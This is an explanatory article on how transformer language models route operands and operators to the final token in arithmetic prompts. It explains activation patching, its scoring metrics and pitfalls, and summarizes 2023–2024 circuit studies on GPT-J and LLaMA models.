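# How Language Models Route Operands and Operators to the Last Token in Arithmetic Prompts

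## How a transformer reads an arithmetic prompt, and how patching traces information inside it

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a symbol or a short number. Given the prompt "226 - 68 =", a model that subtracts correctly gives its highest probability to the token "158". Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass a prompt through a stack of layers. Their ability to subtract comes from training on ordinary text, not from a programmed routine. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, have used short arithmetic problems in pretrained models as a test case since 2023, because each problem has one correct answer and an experimenter can change a single number without changing the rest of the prompt. The models in these studies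 answer in one step, without written working. The experiments broadly agree that attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt and that MLP layers at that position turn them into the answer. Most of the evidence comes from patching, a family of interventions on the model's internal vectors.

### The parts of a transformer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses "226 - 68 =" as its running example. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, encodes every whole number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token, so the prompt has four tokens: "226", "-", "68" and "=". The answer is also a single token, so the model has to predict all of it at once at the fourth position. GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, splits larger integers into several tokens, and the first LLaMA treats every digit as a separate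 token, so experimenters use number ranges that suit each model.

The transformer first turns each token into a vector (4,096 numbers long in GPT-J) and from then on keeps one running vector per position, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write the update at layer l and position t as

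h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + a(l, t) + m(l, t)

where h is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention and m is the output of its MLP. Since every part only adds, the stream after the last layer is the sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers wrote along the way. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the sum at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function rescales the logits into probabilities. The equation describes GPT-J, which runs the attention and the MLP of a layer side by side. In most other models the MLP comes second and also takes in what the attention has just added.

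Attention copies information between positions through many heads that work separately. LLaMA2-7B, the smaller of the two models studied in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Every head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where it attends. At the last token, the head computes a query vector from the residual stream, and it computes a key vector at every position up to and including that one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by √(d/H), where d is the width of the stream and H the number of heads in the layer, and applies a softmax to get attention weights that add up to one. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies. The head uses the value matrix to compute a value vector at each position, averages these vectors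 according to the attention weights, transforms the average with the output matrix, and writes the result into the stream at the last token. A head with a weight of 0.9 on "68" therefore writes mostly a function of the stream at "68". A mask sets the weights on later positions to zero, so the position of "68" can receive information about "226" and "-", but the position of "226" receives nothing from the tokens after it.

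The MLP is a small feed-forward network that takes the vector at one position and returns a vector for the same position. Because it is nonlinear, it can respond to combinations, such as a particular pair of operands, in a way that a weighted copy cannot. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) describe attention as routing information across tokens and the MLP as transforming each position independently.

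The operands and the operator can therefore reach the "=" position only through attention. Before the first layer, the vector at "=" holds the token "=" and, in some designs, its place in the sequence. Both are the same for "226 - 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". Without attention heads, the MLPs at that position would receive identical inputs for the two prompts in every layer, and the model would predict the same token after both. The architecture does not determine the route, however. One head may copy 226 straight to the last token, or an early head may copy it to the position of "68" and a later head may move both numbers to the last token together. Experiments are needed to find which heads do this, in which layers, and how many of them the model needs.

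### Activation patching

Attention weights show where a head attends, but they leave open whether any later part of the model uses what the head wrote. Activation patching tests this by replacing the output of one component with the output that the same component produced on another prompt, the counterfactual prompt. Nikankin and colleagues illustrate it with "226 - 68 =" as the prompt under study and "21 + 17 =" as the counterfactual. The procedure is as follows:

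1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and save the output of every head and every MLP.
2. Run the model on "226 - 68 =" without interference and record the probabilities of 158 and 38.
3. Run "226 - 68 =" again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, for instance head 13 of layer 15 (L15H13, counting from 0) at the last token, overwrite its output with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
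4. Compare the probabilities of 158 and 38 with those from step 2.
5. Repeat for the next component, and average the results over many pairs of prompts.

Swapping a component's output has almost no effect if that output is nearly the same on both prompts. If the output depends on the numbers or the operator and later layers use it, the swap shifts probability away from 158 and, in the clearest case, towards 38.

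Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts above are sums of two numbers that end in "=", so a component that only signals that a number comes next does the same thing in both runs. The experiment does not detect that component, even if the model needs it. They also distinguish two directions of patching. Denoising copies an activation from a prompt that elicits the behaviour into one that does not, and tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies in the opposite direction and tests whether the activation is necessary. When both prompts are well-formed sums, a single patch does some of both, because it removes information that leads to 158 and supplies information that leads to 38.

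Patching derives from causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for separating direct from indirect effects that Judea Pearl set out in 2001. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought it to language models in 2020 to study gender bias. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a variant called causal tracing, which adds random noise to the vectors of the tokens that name a subject, such as a landmark, and then restores the original activations to see where the model recovers the fact. Stolfo and colleagues applied the framework to arithmetic in 2023.

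Each swap needs a separate run of the model. Covering one type of component in GPT-J took Stolfo and colleagues about 15 hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor. To test individual neurons, researchers therefore often start with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each swap from gradients. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an overview of interpretability methods, reports that this needs only two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The estimate is a linear approximation, and Naganna and colleagues use it only to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer, which they then rank again with exact patching.

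### Scoring a patch

Let r be the answer to the prompt that supplies the activation (38 in the example) and r′ the answer to the prompt that the model is running (158). Let P stand for a probability in the ordinary run and P∗ for the same probability after the patch. Stolfo and colleagues define the indirect effect as

IE = ½ [ (P∗(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P∗(r′)) / P∗(r′) ]

The r term is the relative gain of the counterfactual's answer, and the r′ term is the relative loss of the original answer. Nikankin and colleagues use the same score with the letters swapped, as do Naganna and colleagues (2026).

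In an invented example, patching a head raises P(r) from 0.02 to 0.20 and lowers P(r′) from 0.60 to 0.30. The r term is 0.18 / 0.02 = 9, the r′ term is 0.30 / 0.30 = 1, and IE = ½ (9 + 1) = 5. The r term is nine times as large as the r′ term, even though the original answer lost more probability (0.30) than the counterfactual's answer gained (0.18).

The reason is clear when the formula is rearranged as IE = ½ [ P∗(r)/P(r) + P(r′)/P∗(r′) ] − 1. The score averages two ratios, and either can be very large if its denominator is tiny. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that P(r) had started at 0.0002 and risen by the same 0.18. The increase would be 900 times the starting value and the score would be 450.5, even though the patch moved no more probability than before. Or suppose that P(r) rises from 0.0002 to 0.002 and P(r′) stays at 0.60. The score is 4.5, almost as high as in the first example,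 although the model still prefers the original answer by a factor of 300. Scores can't fall below −1, however strongly a component works against the counterfactual's answer.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the MLP part of the experiment on GPT-J with addition, subtraction and multiplication. They drew operands from 1 to 250 (1 to 23 for multiplication), kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly, and patched one MLP layer at a time at the last token. Using Stolfo and colleagues' score, they reproduced a very sharp peak across the layers. They found that the r term usually dominates the score because its denominator, the probability the model gives the counterfactual's answer before the patch, is tiny. Dividing by this small number magnifies the differences between layers.

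Stolfo and colleagues also checked a second score, the sum of the changes in the logarithms of the two probabilities, which identified the same sites. This agreement supports the location of the effect more than its size. In the invented examples, the logarithmic score is about 3.0 where IE is 5 and about 7.5 where IE is 450.5, so a single pair of prompts can't dominate an average in the same way. When the two answers differ, this score equals the change in the logit difference, the logit of r minus the logit of r′, because the softmax rescales both by the same factor. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference as the standard metric. Heimersheim and Nanda do too, but they note that it can mislead when an intervention damages the model. Damage tends to flatten the model's predictions, and because the original answer starts with the higher probability, it falls furthest. The logit difference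 then moves as if the patch had transferred information. Looking at the two answers separately reveals the problem.

### Other tests and what they can show

In ordinary patching, the altered vector passes through every later layer, so the measured effect combines all the routes from the component to the output. Path patching confines the change to one route by swapping in the counterfactual output of one component and holding the others at their values from the original run. When a head and a later MLP both affect the answer, the head may act only through the MLP, or it may also write towards the answer itself while the MLP adjusts the strength of the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching gives the same picture in both cases and that path patching distinguishes them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to trace how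 GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues generalized the method to any number of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, calls it the most widely accepted technique in the field but adds that on its own it only identifies important heads. The results depend heavily on which components are frozen. The algorithm that Zhang, Wan and colleagues print for arithmetic keeps every node except the patched one at its original value. Read literally, this also freezes the later MLPs, so a head that affects the answer only through an MLP would barely register.

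Mean ablation removes a component's specific contribution without a paired prompt by replacing the component's output with its average over many prompts. This removes what is particular to "226 - 68 =" and keeps what all the prompts have in common. Setting the output to zero is a cruder alternative, which Heimersheim and Nanda regard as slightly less principled because zero has no special meaning inside the model. A large drop in performance shows that the model needs the specific information the component supplied. Nikankin and colleagues average over arithmetic prompts with all four operators, so the replacement removes information about the specific operator as well as the numbers. An average over additions alone would preserve the information that the operator is "+", so a head that carries the operator could look unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues average over counterfactual sentences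 that contain no calculation.

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's performance remains when the experimenter ablates everything outside a circuit, the subset of components thought to carry out the task. The scale usually runs from 0 for the fully ablated model to 1 for the intact model. Studies measure performance differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. High faithfulness shows that the circuit is sufficient on the tested prompts, but not that it is the smallest possible one. It also means more for a small circuit than for a large one. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. A circuit can also score well despite missing helpful components if it leaves out components that lower the correct answer's score.

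The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Without changing the model's computation, it applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector as if it were the final one and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Applying the lens to the last token at each layer shows where the stream begins to favour 158. A low score is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because a vector can hold information in a form that only later layers convert into an answer. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons whose output vectors encode features for later processing instead of answer tokens. Zhang and colleagues also use the unembedding matrix, to measure how closely the input and output of an MLP resemble the unembedding vectors of the two operands and the answer.

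A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a given quantity from the model's vectors. For each layer and position, Nikankin and colleagues train a probe to predict which of 1,000 possible answers is correct from the residual stream, then test it on held-out prompts. Probes can find information that the logit lens misses because they learn their own directions instead of using the unembedding matrix. High accuracy shows that the answer or an operand can be read linearly at that point, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it there.

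### Why a component can matter in one test and not in another

Redundancy is one cause. If two heads each copy "68" to the last token, patching either one alone changes little because the other still delivers the number, so a sweep that patches one head at a time would miss both. Transformers also sometimes compensate for a disabled head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found backup heads that take over when the heads that normally supply the name are disabled. *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 study of this self-repair, found that the compensation recovers about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 10 to the answer's logit would lower the logit by only about 3.

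Dependence between components produces the opposite problem. The calculation needs both operands, so a patch that supplies only one may not move the model to either of the answers being measured. If a head carries only the second operand, copying its output from "21 + 17 =" into "226 - 68 =" should make a model that calculates perfectly answer 226 − 17 = 209. The indirect effect would include the drop in the probability of 158 but no gain for 38. Since the r term usually dominates the score, the head could rank well below its true importance. A counterfactual that changes only the second operand avoids this problem, because the answer r is then 209.

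The choice of counterfactual prompt determines which components patching can detect. Stolfo and colleagues use pairs such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which have different operands but the same result, 32. A component that carries operands gives different outputs on the two prompts, so patching it can affect the prediction, whereas a component that carries only the result gives the same output on both and shows no effect. Zhang and colleagues instead change "42 plus 34 is equal to" to "42 nothing 34 is equal to". This test detects heads whose behaviour depends on there being a calculation to do, but it would miss a head that copies 42 to the last token in the same way in both sentences.

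The method of corruption matters even when the same tokens are corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods in GPT-J: replacing the operands with other numbers and adding random noise to the operands' vectors. Replacement gave up to four times sharper localization in the MLP layers for addition and subtraction, while the two methods gave nearly the same results for multiplication. They prefer replacement because noise creates inputs unlike any the model was trained on and can break the mechanism under study.

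Zhang and Nanda's clearest example uses the sentences about John and Mary. Three heads in GPT-2 small, the name movers, copy the recipient's name to the last token, and four others, the S-inhibition heads, steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which made the other name the right answer, patching scored by the logit difference detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and only one name mover. When they instead replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones, keeping the same model and metric, patching detected all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads. By the same logic, an arithmetic counterfactual that changes only the operator will tend to detect the heads that carry the operator and miss those that carry the numbers.

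## 2023: Layer-by-layer evidence from causal mediation analysis

Stolfo and colleagues presented their study at the EMNLP conference in December 2023. They patched the attention and the MLP of every layer in GPT-J, at every token position, and concluded that attention brings the operands and the operator to the last token, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. Their argument depends largely on how they paired the prompts. In the main experiment, the two prompts have different numbers and different answers. In another version, the numbers differ but the answer stays the same, and in another only the operator changes. Two control experiments use tasks that require no calculation.

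### Prompts and measurements

The study uses six templates for each of the four operators. For addition, four are questions, such as "Q: How much is 25 plus 7? A:" and "Q: What is the sum of 25 and 7? A:". The other two are the unfinished sentence "The sum of 25 and 7 is" and the formula "25 + 7 =". The templates for subtraction, multiplication and division have the same form, with words such as "minus", "product" and "ratio". The last token can be a colon, the word "is" or an equals sign, and the operator comes either between the numbers or before them. A component with a large average effect across all six templates is unlikely to depend on one particular last token.

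The operands and the answer all lie between 1 and 300. GPT-J encodes whole numbers up to about 520 as single tokens, according to Nikankin and colleagues, so replacing one operand with another keeps the prompt the same length and its positions aligned. The limit on the answer also keeps the operands of a multiplication small, since even 18 × 18 = 324 exceeds it.

Each prompt begins with two solved examples, because GPT-J is weak at arithmetic without them. With the examples, and counting only the permitted answers as candidates, the model gets 82.8% of multiplications right, 78.0% of subtractions, 69.3% of additions and 40.8% of divisions. Nikankin and colleagues later tested GPT-J without examples, on the bare formula with operands from 0 to 300, and it got 23% of additions and 9% of subtractions right. The two tests also differ in their templates and range of possible answers, so the examples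 may not account for the whole gap.

Stolfo and colleagues drew 50 pairs of prompts for each combination of operator and template, 1,200 pairs in all. They replaced the entire output of one layer's attention or MLP at one position at a time. They scored each replacement by its indirect effect, which is the average of the counterfactual answer's relative gain in probability and the original answer's relative loss, and then averaged the scores over the pairs. The pairs included prompts that GPT-J answers wrongly, whereas most later circuit studies kept only prompts that the model answers correctly.

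### Three places where patching matters

When the operands and the answer both change, the effect is concentrated in the first MLP at the operand tokens, the attention at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs at the last token around layer 20.

When an experimenter replaces the first MLP's output at the position of "25" with its output for "41", the residual stream there still contains the embedding of "25", because the MLP only adds to it. The prediction changes anyway, so later layers must rely on what the first MLP adds about the number, and not just on the token's embedding.

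The other two places are both at the last token, in the order that the authors' account requires. Attention writes prompt-dependent information in layers 11 to 18, and the MLP effect peaks immediately afterwards, at layers 19 and 20. The peak appears in the same layers for all four operators, but its height varies, which the authors connect to how well GPT-J performs each operation.

This pattern also fits a different account. At the position of "7" in "25 + 7 =", the model already has access to both numbers and the operator. It could calculate 32 there, copy it to the last token with attention, and use the late MLPs only to raise the answer's score. Pairs of random sums can't distinguish the two accounts, because the operands and the answer change together, so every component that carries either shows an effect.

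### Changing the operands without changing the answer

Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of sums with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, to separate information about the operands from information about the answer. With these pairs, only components that carry information about the operands should show an effect.

The effect of attention at the last token barely changed. The effect of the late MLPs at the last token nearly disappeared. To put a number on the drop, the study defines the relative importance of a set of MLPs, M∗, as its share of the effect of all the MLPs in the model, M:

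RI(M∗) = Σ log(IE(m) + 1) over m in M∗, divided by Σ log(IE(m) + 1) over m in M

Each m is one layer's MLP at one position. For the late site, M∗ contains the last-token MLPs from the middle layer up (layer 14 and above in GPT-J). Adding 1 to the indirect effect cancels the "− 1" in its formula and leaves the average of two probability ratios. If a component changes nothing, this average is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the component adds nothing to either sum. The logarithm also limits the influence of very large scores. For example, if two components have scores of 5 and 450, the larger score makes up 99% of the raw total but only 77% of the total after adding 1 to each score and taking logarithms.

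The late last-token MLPs accounted for 40.2% of the effect with random operands and 4.4% with the answer held constant. Their share could have fallen because their own effect shrank or because the effect of the other MLPs grew. The ratio of their effect to that of the other MLPs fell from about 0.67 to 0.05. If the other MLPs had the same total effect in both conditions, the late MLPs' effect was about 93% smaller with the answer held constant.

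This result shows that the late MLPs' contribution to the prediction depends mainly on the answer and very little on which numbers led to it. This is evidence against these MLPs merely passing the operands on to a later stage. It does not by itself rule out the model calculating 32 at the position of "7", because late MLPs that only strengthen an existing answer would also behave identically on the two prompts.

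The attention result is the evidence against that account. If attention delivered a finished 32, its output would be much the same for 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, and patching it would have little effect. The effect persisted, so attention's output at the last token still depends on the particular operands. The model must therefore combine them after attention has acted, and the MLPs are the only other components that add to the residual stream at that position. This is why the mechanism is summarized as attention moving information and MLPs computing.

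The persistence of the attention effect also fits a transfer spread over several layers better than one performed by a single layer, although the authors did not test this directly. If a single attention layer brought both operands to the last token, patching that layer would replace 25 and 7 with 14 and 18 at once, the MLPs would add them to get 32, and the patch would appear to do nothing. An effect arises only if the patch leaves the last token with a mixture, for instance 14 from the patched layer and 7 from another.

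Scoring complicates the comparison between the two conditions. The largest scores in the main experiment occur when an unlikely answer rises from a tiny starting probability, which can't happen when the two prompts share an answer. In that case the formula reduces to ½ (q + 1/q) − 1, where q is the answer's probability after the patch divided by its probability before. Doubling and halving the probability both give 0.25. Some of the fall from 40.2% to 4.4% may therefore reflect the loss of these very large scores, which Zhang and Nanda found to sharpen the peak in the MLP layers. The attention result is harder to attribute to scoring, because the attention effect survived the same change of formula.

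For the same-answer pairs, Stolfo and colleagues also tested the model's actual predictions instead of probabilities, counting how often patching an MLP turned a wrong answer into a right one and how often it did the reverse. Corrections were more frequent when they patched layers 19 and 20, and new errors were more frequent at layers 14 to 17. For example, if GPT-J gets 25 + 7 wrong but 14 + 18 right, the MLP output from the successful run contains evidence for 32, and copying it into the failing run supplies what was missing. The errors at the earlier layers suggest that those MLPs still handle information about particular operands, which no longer matches the rest of the stream after patching. If so, the calculation is spread over several layers, and treating layers 14 and up as one site hides a difference between them.

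### Changing only the operator

The operator must also reach the last token, since 25 and 7 give 32, 18 or 175 depending on the operator. In an appendix, Stolfo and colleagues kept the operands fixed and changed the word or symbol for the operation. They again found high effects in early MLPs in the middle of the prompt, in attention at the last token, and in middle-to-late MLPs at the last token. The late MLPs accounted for 31.4% of the MLP effect, compared with 40.2% when the operands changed.

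The result supports the view that the operator takes the same general route as the operands, with the attention effect in the early-to-middle layers. This experiment is less informative than the operand experiment because it has no version that keeps the answer constant. Changing "plus" to "minus" nearly always changes the answer, so a late MLP could show an effect because it responds to the operator, because it writes the answer, or both.

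### Number retrieval and factual recall

Stolfo and colleagues used two tasks without arithmetic to test whether GPT-J's late MLPs at the last token matter for predictions in general, or for predicting numbers in general.

The retrieval task uses prompts of the form "Paul has 4 pencils and 9 apples. How many apples does Paul have?", with random numbers and names of things such as animals, fruits and office tools. The answer is a number, as in the arithmetic prompts, but the model only has to find it in the text. GPT-J answers 86.7% of these questions correctly. The strongest MLP effect was at the tokens that name the thing the question asks about, with a weaker effect at the end of the prompt in layers 14 to 20.

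The factual recall experiment used six relations from LAMA, a benchmark that expresses facts from a knowledge base as sentences. For example, the prompt "Paris is the capital of" should lead to "France". Each relation had 100 pairs of prompts that differed only in the subject. GPT-J's accuracy was 65.0% when the possible answers were limited to objects that occur in the six relations. The main effect was in early MLPs at the subject tokens, which agrees with earlier causal-tracing work on factual associations.

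| Task | What differs between the two prompts | Share of MLP effect from late last-token MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Operands and answer | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic | Operator and answer | 31.4% |
| Arithmetic | Operands only | 4.4% |
| Number retrieval | The thing asked about | 8.7% |
| Factual recall | The subject | 4.2% |

The retrieval figure matters most, since it shows that the need to output a number does not explain the 40.2%. The table doesn't show that the layers are used only for arithmetic, because retrieval also produced an effect at the last token in layers 14 to 20, which overlap with the layers active in arithmetic. Retrieval's share at that token is small partly because the effect at the queried item is so large.

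The researchers therefore looked inside layer 19, whose MLP had the largest effect of the late last-token MLPs in every task. They patched that MLP's output one dimension at a time and called each of its 4,096 dimensions a neuron. Nikankin and colleagues use the word for the units inside the MLP, before the matrix that produces its output, so the two studies' neuron counts are not comparable. For each task, the researchers ranked the dimensions by average indirect effect, kept the top 400, and counted how many of these each pair of tasks shared. They restricted the answers to numbers from 1 to 20 in all the numerical tasks so that every list came from the same set of possible answers.

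Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared 50% of their top 400 dimensions. Arithmetic and number retrieval shared 22% to 23%, and arithmetic and factual recall shared 9% to 10%. Two random lists of 400 out of 4,096 dimensions would share 9.8% on average, so the overlap with factual recall is at chance level and the overlap with retrieval is more than twice that. Some of layer 19's activity therefore appears to serve numerical answers in general, and a larger part is common to arithmetic in both notations.

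The authors infer that the circuits for these tasks are distinct even when they use similar layers. They also note that the comparison ignores the size of the effects, so a dimension that ranks 1st in one list and 400th in another counts as fully shared. The cut-off at 400 is also a choice. If only a few dozen dimensions have large effects in a task, the order of the rest of its list may be largely noise, and the overlap between tasks would understate how much they have in common.

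### Three operands

The study also found that the late MLP effect appeared in Pythia 2.8B, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 1,000 sets of operands for each of 29 templates raised the model's accuracy on three-operand questions, such as "What is the sum of 4 and the product of 2 and 3?", from 0.9% to 39.7%. Before fine-tuning, the only notable MLP effects were in the early layers at the operands and in the last layer at the last token. Afterwards, the middle-to-late effect appeared as well, and its share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. With the answer held constant, the fine-tuned model's share was still 13.6%, so the separation between operands and answer was much less clean than with two operands in GPT-J.

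### What patching whole layers leaves open

The largest gap in this evidence on routing is that Stolfo and colleagues treated each layer's attention as one block. GPT-J has 16 heads per layer, so layers 11 to 18 contain 128 heads, but the experiment scores only their combined output in each layer. A single head might be responsible for a layer's whole effect, or one head might carry the first operand and another the second. Two heads might also push the prediction in opposite directions and largely cancel in the combined score. Stolfo and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest identifying the specific heads as a next step.

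Block-level patching also shows only that the attention output at the last token depends on the operands, not that the heads read them directly from the operand tokens. In "Q: How much is 25 plus 7? A:", earlier layers could first have copied the numbers to the question mark or to "A". Distinguishing these two routes would require analyzing attention weights or patching one path at a time.

Similar caution applies to the effect sizes, because each score is a relative change in probability. The locations are better supported than any ranking by size, since Nikankin and colleagues report that the most effective components stay the same when they compute their version of the score from logits instead of probabilities.

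The study also did not measure faithfulness, meaning whether its three sites are enough for the task. It patched one component at a time and never ablated the rest of the model to see how much accuracy survived. The setting is narrow, because the numbers are single tokens and the answer is due at the last position. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), who trained a small transformer from scratch on binary addition and multiplication, note in *Arithmetic with Language Models* that this is a simplification. The experiments on GPT-J do not cover models that write an answer digit by digit, which have to run once for every digit and take their earlier output into account.

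Later studies have replaced this layer-level map with finer ones, but its outline has held up in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the search using only prompts that contain no solved examples and that the model answers correctly. They again found that a few heads carry operand and operator information to the last token. They could read the answer there with a linear probe from layer 17 onwards, shortly before the peak that the 2023 study found at layers 19 and 20. In *All for One* (2025), Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues later concluded that the last token receives this information in only a few middle layers.

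Work on individual heads began soon after the study. Zhang and colleagues credit it with finding the key attention layers but criticize it for not explaining what they do. Yu and Ananiadou (2024) make a similar criticism in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*. They disabled GPT-J's heads one at a time by setting their parameters to zero. On two-digit problems, disabling L13H9 reduced subtraction accuracy from 78.6% to 41.8%, and disabling L14H14 reduced division accuracy from 51.5% to 34.4% but left addition at 97.0%.

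Both of these heads are in layers 11 to 18, as is L15H6, another of the five heads whose removal did the most damage overall. The other two, L7H0 and L0H11, are in earlier layers. This does not necessarily contradict the 2023 result, because zeroing a head disables it at every position, whereas the 2023 result concerns only what attention in layers 11 to 18 writes at the last token. A head in layer 0 might, for example, help prepare the numbers at their own positions before a later head copies them.

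## 2024: Identifying individual operand and operator heads

Two studies from 2024 each tested every attention head of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model separately, whereas the 2023 experiments had patched whole layers. Zhang and colleagues found heads in LLaMA2-7B that attend to the operands or to the operator, and concluded that later MLPs turn this information into the answer. Yu and Ananiadou studied the older Llama-7B and concluded that some heads do part of the arithmetic. Both models have 1,024 heads, but Meta trained them separately, so L17H22 in one has no particular relation to L17H22 in the other.

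### Sentences, digits and counterfactuals

Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences from 36 templates, including formulas ("3 + 5 ="), statements ("The addition of 3 and 5 is") and questions ("Q: How much is 3 plus 5? A:"). The model assigned the correct next token an average probability of 82%, and the researchers kept only the sentences it completed correctly.

They describe the numbers as single tokens. That would be true of 25 and 226 in GPT-J, but the printed examples indicate that LLaMA2-7B reads and writes one digit at a time. After "281 + 135 =", the next token is 4, the first digit of 416. Another prompt, "42 plus 34 is equal to 7", already contains the first digit of 76, so the model only has to supply the 6. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the operands, so adding 2 and 4 is enough.

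If the operands and the answer must each fit in one token, there are only 55 possible addition problems, because only 55 ordered pairs of digits sum to 9 or less. The 10,000 sentences therefore vary the wording far more than the arithmetic. The operand heads in this study fetch single digits, so the results do not establish whether one head can fetch a complete number such as 226.

The counterfactual prompts remove the calculation but keep the sentence structure, as in "42 nothing 34 is equal to 7" or "3 < 5 =", which replaces "3 + 5 =". The model's top prediction changes from 8, with a probability of 53%, after "3 + 5 =" to 2, with 25%, after "3 < 5 =".

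### Patching 1,024 heads

Zhang and colleagues patched one head at a time at the last token and measured the relative change in the logit of the correct answer:

s = (patched logit − original logit) / original logit

They averaged s over many pairs of sentences and called a head a key head if it lowered the logit by more than 5%.

The printed algorithm for path patching freezes the later MLPs too, but the paper's appendix freezes only the other attention heads and lets the MLPs recompute. Under the appendix's procedure, a head's score includes its effect through later MLPs but not its effect through later heads. The near-zero scores before layer 12 therefore show only that no early head has much influence at the last token without the help of other heads. Early heads may still help to prepare the numbers.

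Fewer than 5% of the 1,024 heads (at most 51) passed the threshold. L12H22 had the largest reported effect, a 14.0% drop in the answer's logit. According to Zhang and colleagues, the key heads begin at layer 12 and are concentrated in layers 12 to 17. But only five of their ten strongest heads are in that range (L12H22, L13H11, L14H27, L15H26 and L16H0). L11H8 comes before it, and L18H24, L18H26, L22H25 and L30H31 come after it.

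The same heads serve several operations. Addition and subtraction share almost all of their key heads, though the effects differ in size. Multiplication and division have more key heads. Zhang and colleagues separately tested exponentiation with prompts that used the symbol "∧" or the word "power", and found five key heads: L11H8, L12H22, L13H11, L14H2 and L15H15.

The number of key heads depends on an arbitrary threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda note that logits have no fixed baseline, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, a patch that lowers the answer's logit from 20 to 17.2 reduces it by 14%. If every logit were 40 higher, the same patch would lower it from 60 to 57.2, a drop of 4.7%, which is below the threshold. On any one prompt, such a shift doesn't change the order of the heads, so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

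Measuring a raw logit can also make a head look important when it raises the scores of all digits equally. The counterfactual prompts reduce this risk. In the printed examples, the model still predicts a digit after the altered prompt, so a head that only signals that a digit comes next should behave much the same in both runs.

### Attention patterns and knockouts

To see what the key heads attend to, Zhang and colleagues averaged the attention weights at the last token over 1,000 sentences. L12H22 and L13H11 attend mainly to the two numbers, while L14H2 and L11H8 attend mainly to the operator, whether it is a symbol such as "+" or a word such as "plus".

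These weights show which positions a head reads, but the vector at a position holds more than its own token. In "4 + 3 =", the vector at "+" may already hold information about the preceding 4, and the vector at "3" may hold information about everything before it. An operator head could therefore also deliver the first operand, and an operand head could deliver the operator. The head's value matrix also determines which part of the vector it copies, so a head that attends to "3" might pass on only that the number is odd, or only that it is small.

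L12H22 writes a weighted sum of the vectors it reads at the two operands. If the weights were equal and the vectors encoded only the digits, "7 − 2" and "2 − 7" would produce the same output. Subtraction and division depend on operand order, so the order must come from unequal weights, position information in the vectors, or another head.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much the model depends on the key heads by mean ablation, using averages over the counterfactual sentences. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the heads cumulatively, starting with the one that had the largest patching effect, but changed by no more than about 2% when they removed heads in random order. Removing the ten strongest heads reduced accuracy on the generated sentences by 69%. Removing the five exponentiation heads reduced accuracy on exponentiation by 66% when the prompt used the symbol and 62% when it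 used the word.

For example, the intact model completes "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172" with 8, but after the knockout its first choice is 3, which repeats the starting year. Removing the key heads left general ability almost unchanged, with accuracy on the humanities part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, falling from 42.9% to 42.6%.

The random order is a weak control because more than 95% of heads have little effect on the answer, so a random selection consists mostly of such heads. The comparison shows that removing ten arbitrary heads is not enough to cause the damage. Removing random heads from layers 12 to 17 would have been a harder test, because it would have shown whether the damage depends on the selected heads or results from any disturbance to those layers.

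Zhang and colleagues also used their ranking to choose which heads to fine-tune. Fine-tuning only the top 32 heads raised LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 14.6% to 27.4%, while fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 24.6%.

### What a changed operand head shows

The counterfactual prompts remove the operator but keep both numbers, so if the output of an operand head differs between "3 + 5 =" and "3 < 5 =", the numbers cannot be the reason.

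The transformer's causal mask narrows down the possible reasons. The "3" comes before the changed symbol, so its residual stream is identical in the two runs, and what the head copies from it can change only if its attention weight changes. This could happen, for example, if the last token holds different information and so produces a different query. The "5" comes after the changed symbol, so its vector may differ too, and the head may copy information about the operator along with the number. In a template such as "The addition of 3 and 5 is", the operation comes before both numbers and may affect both vectors.

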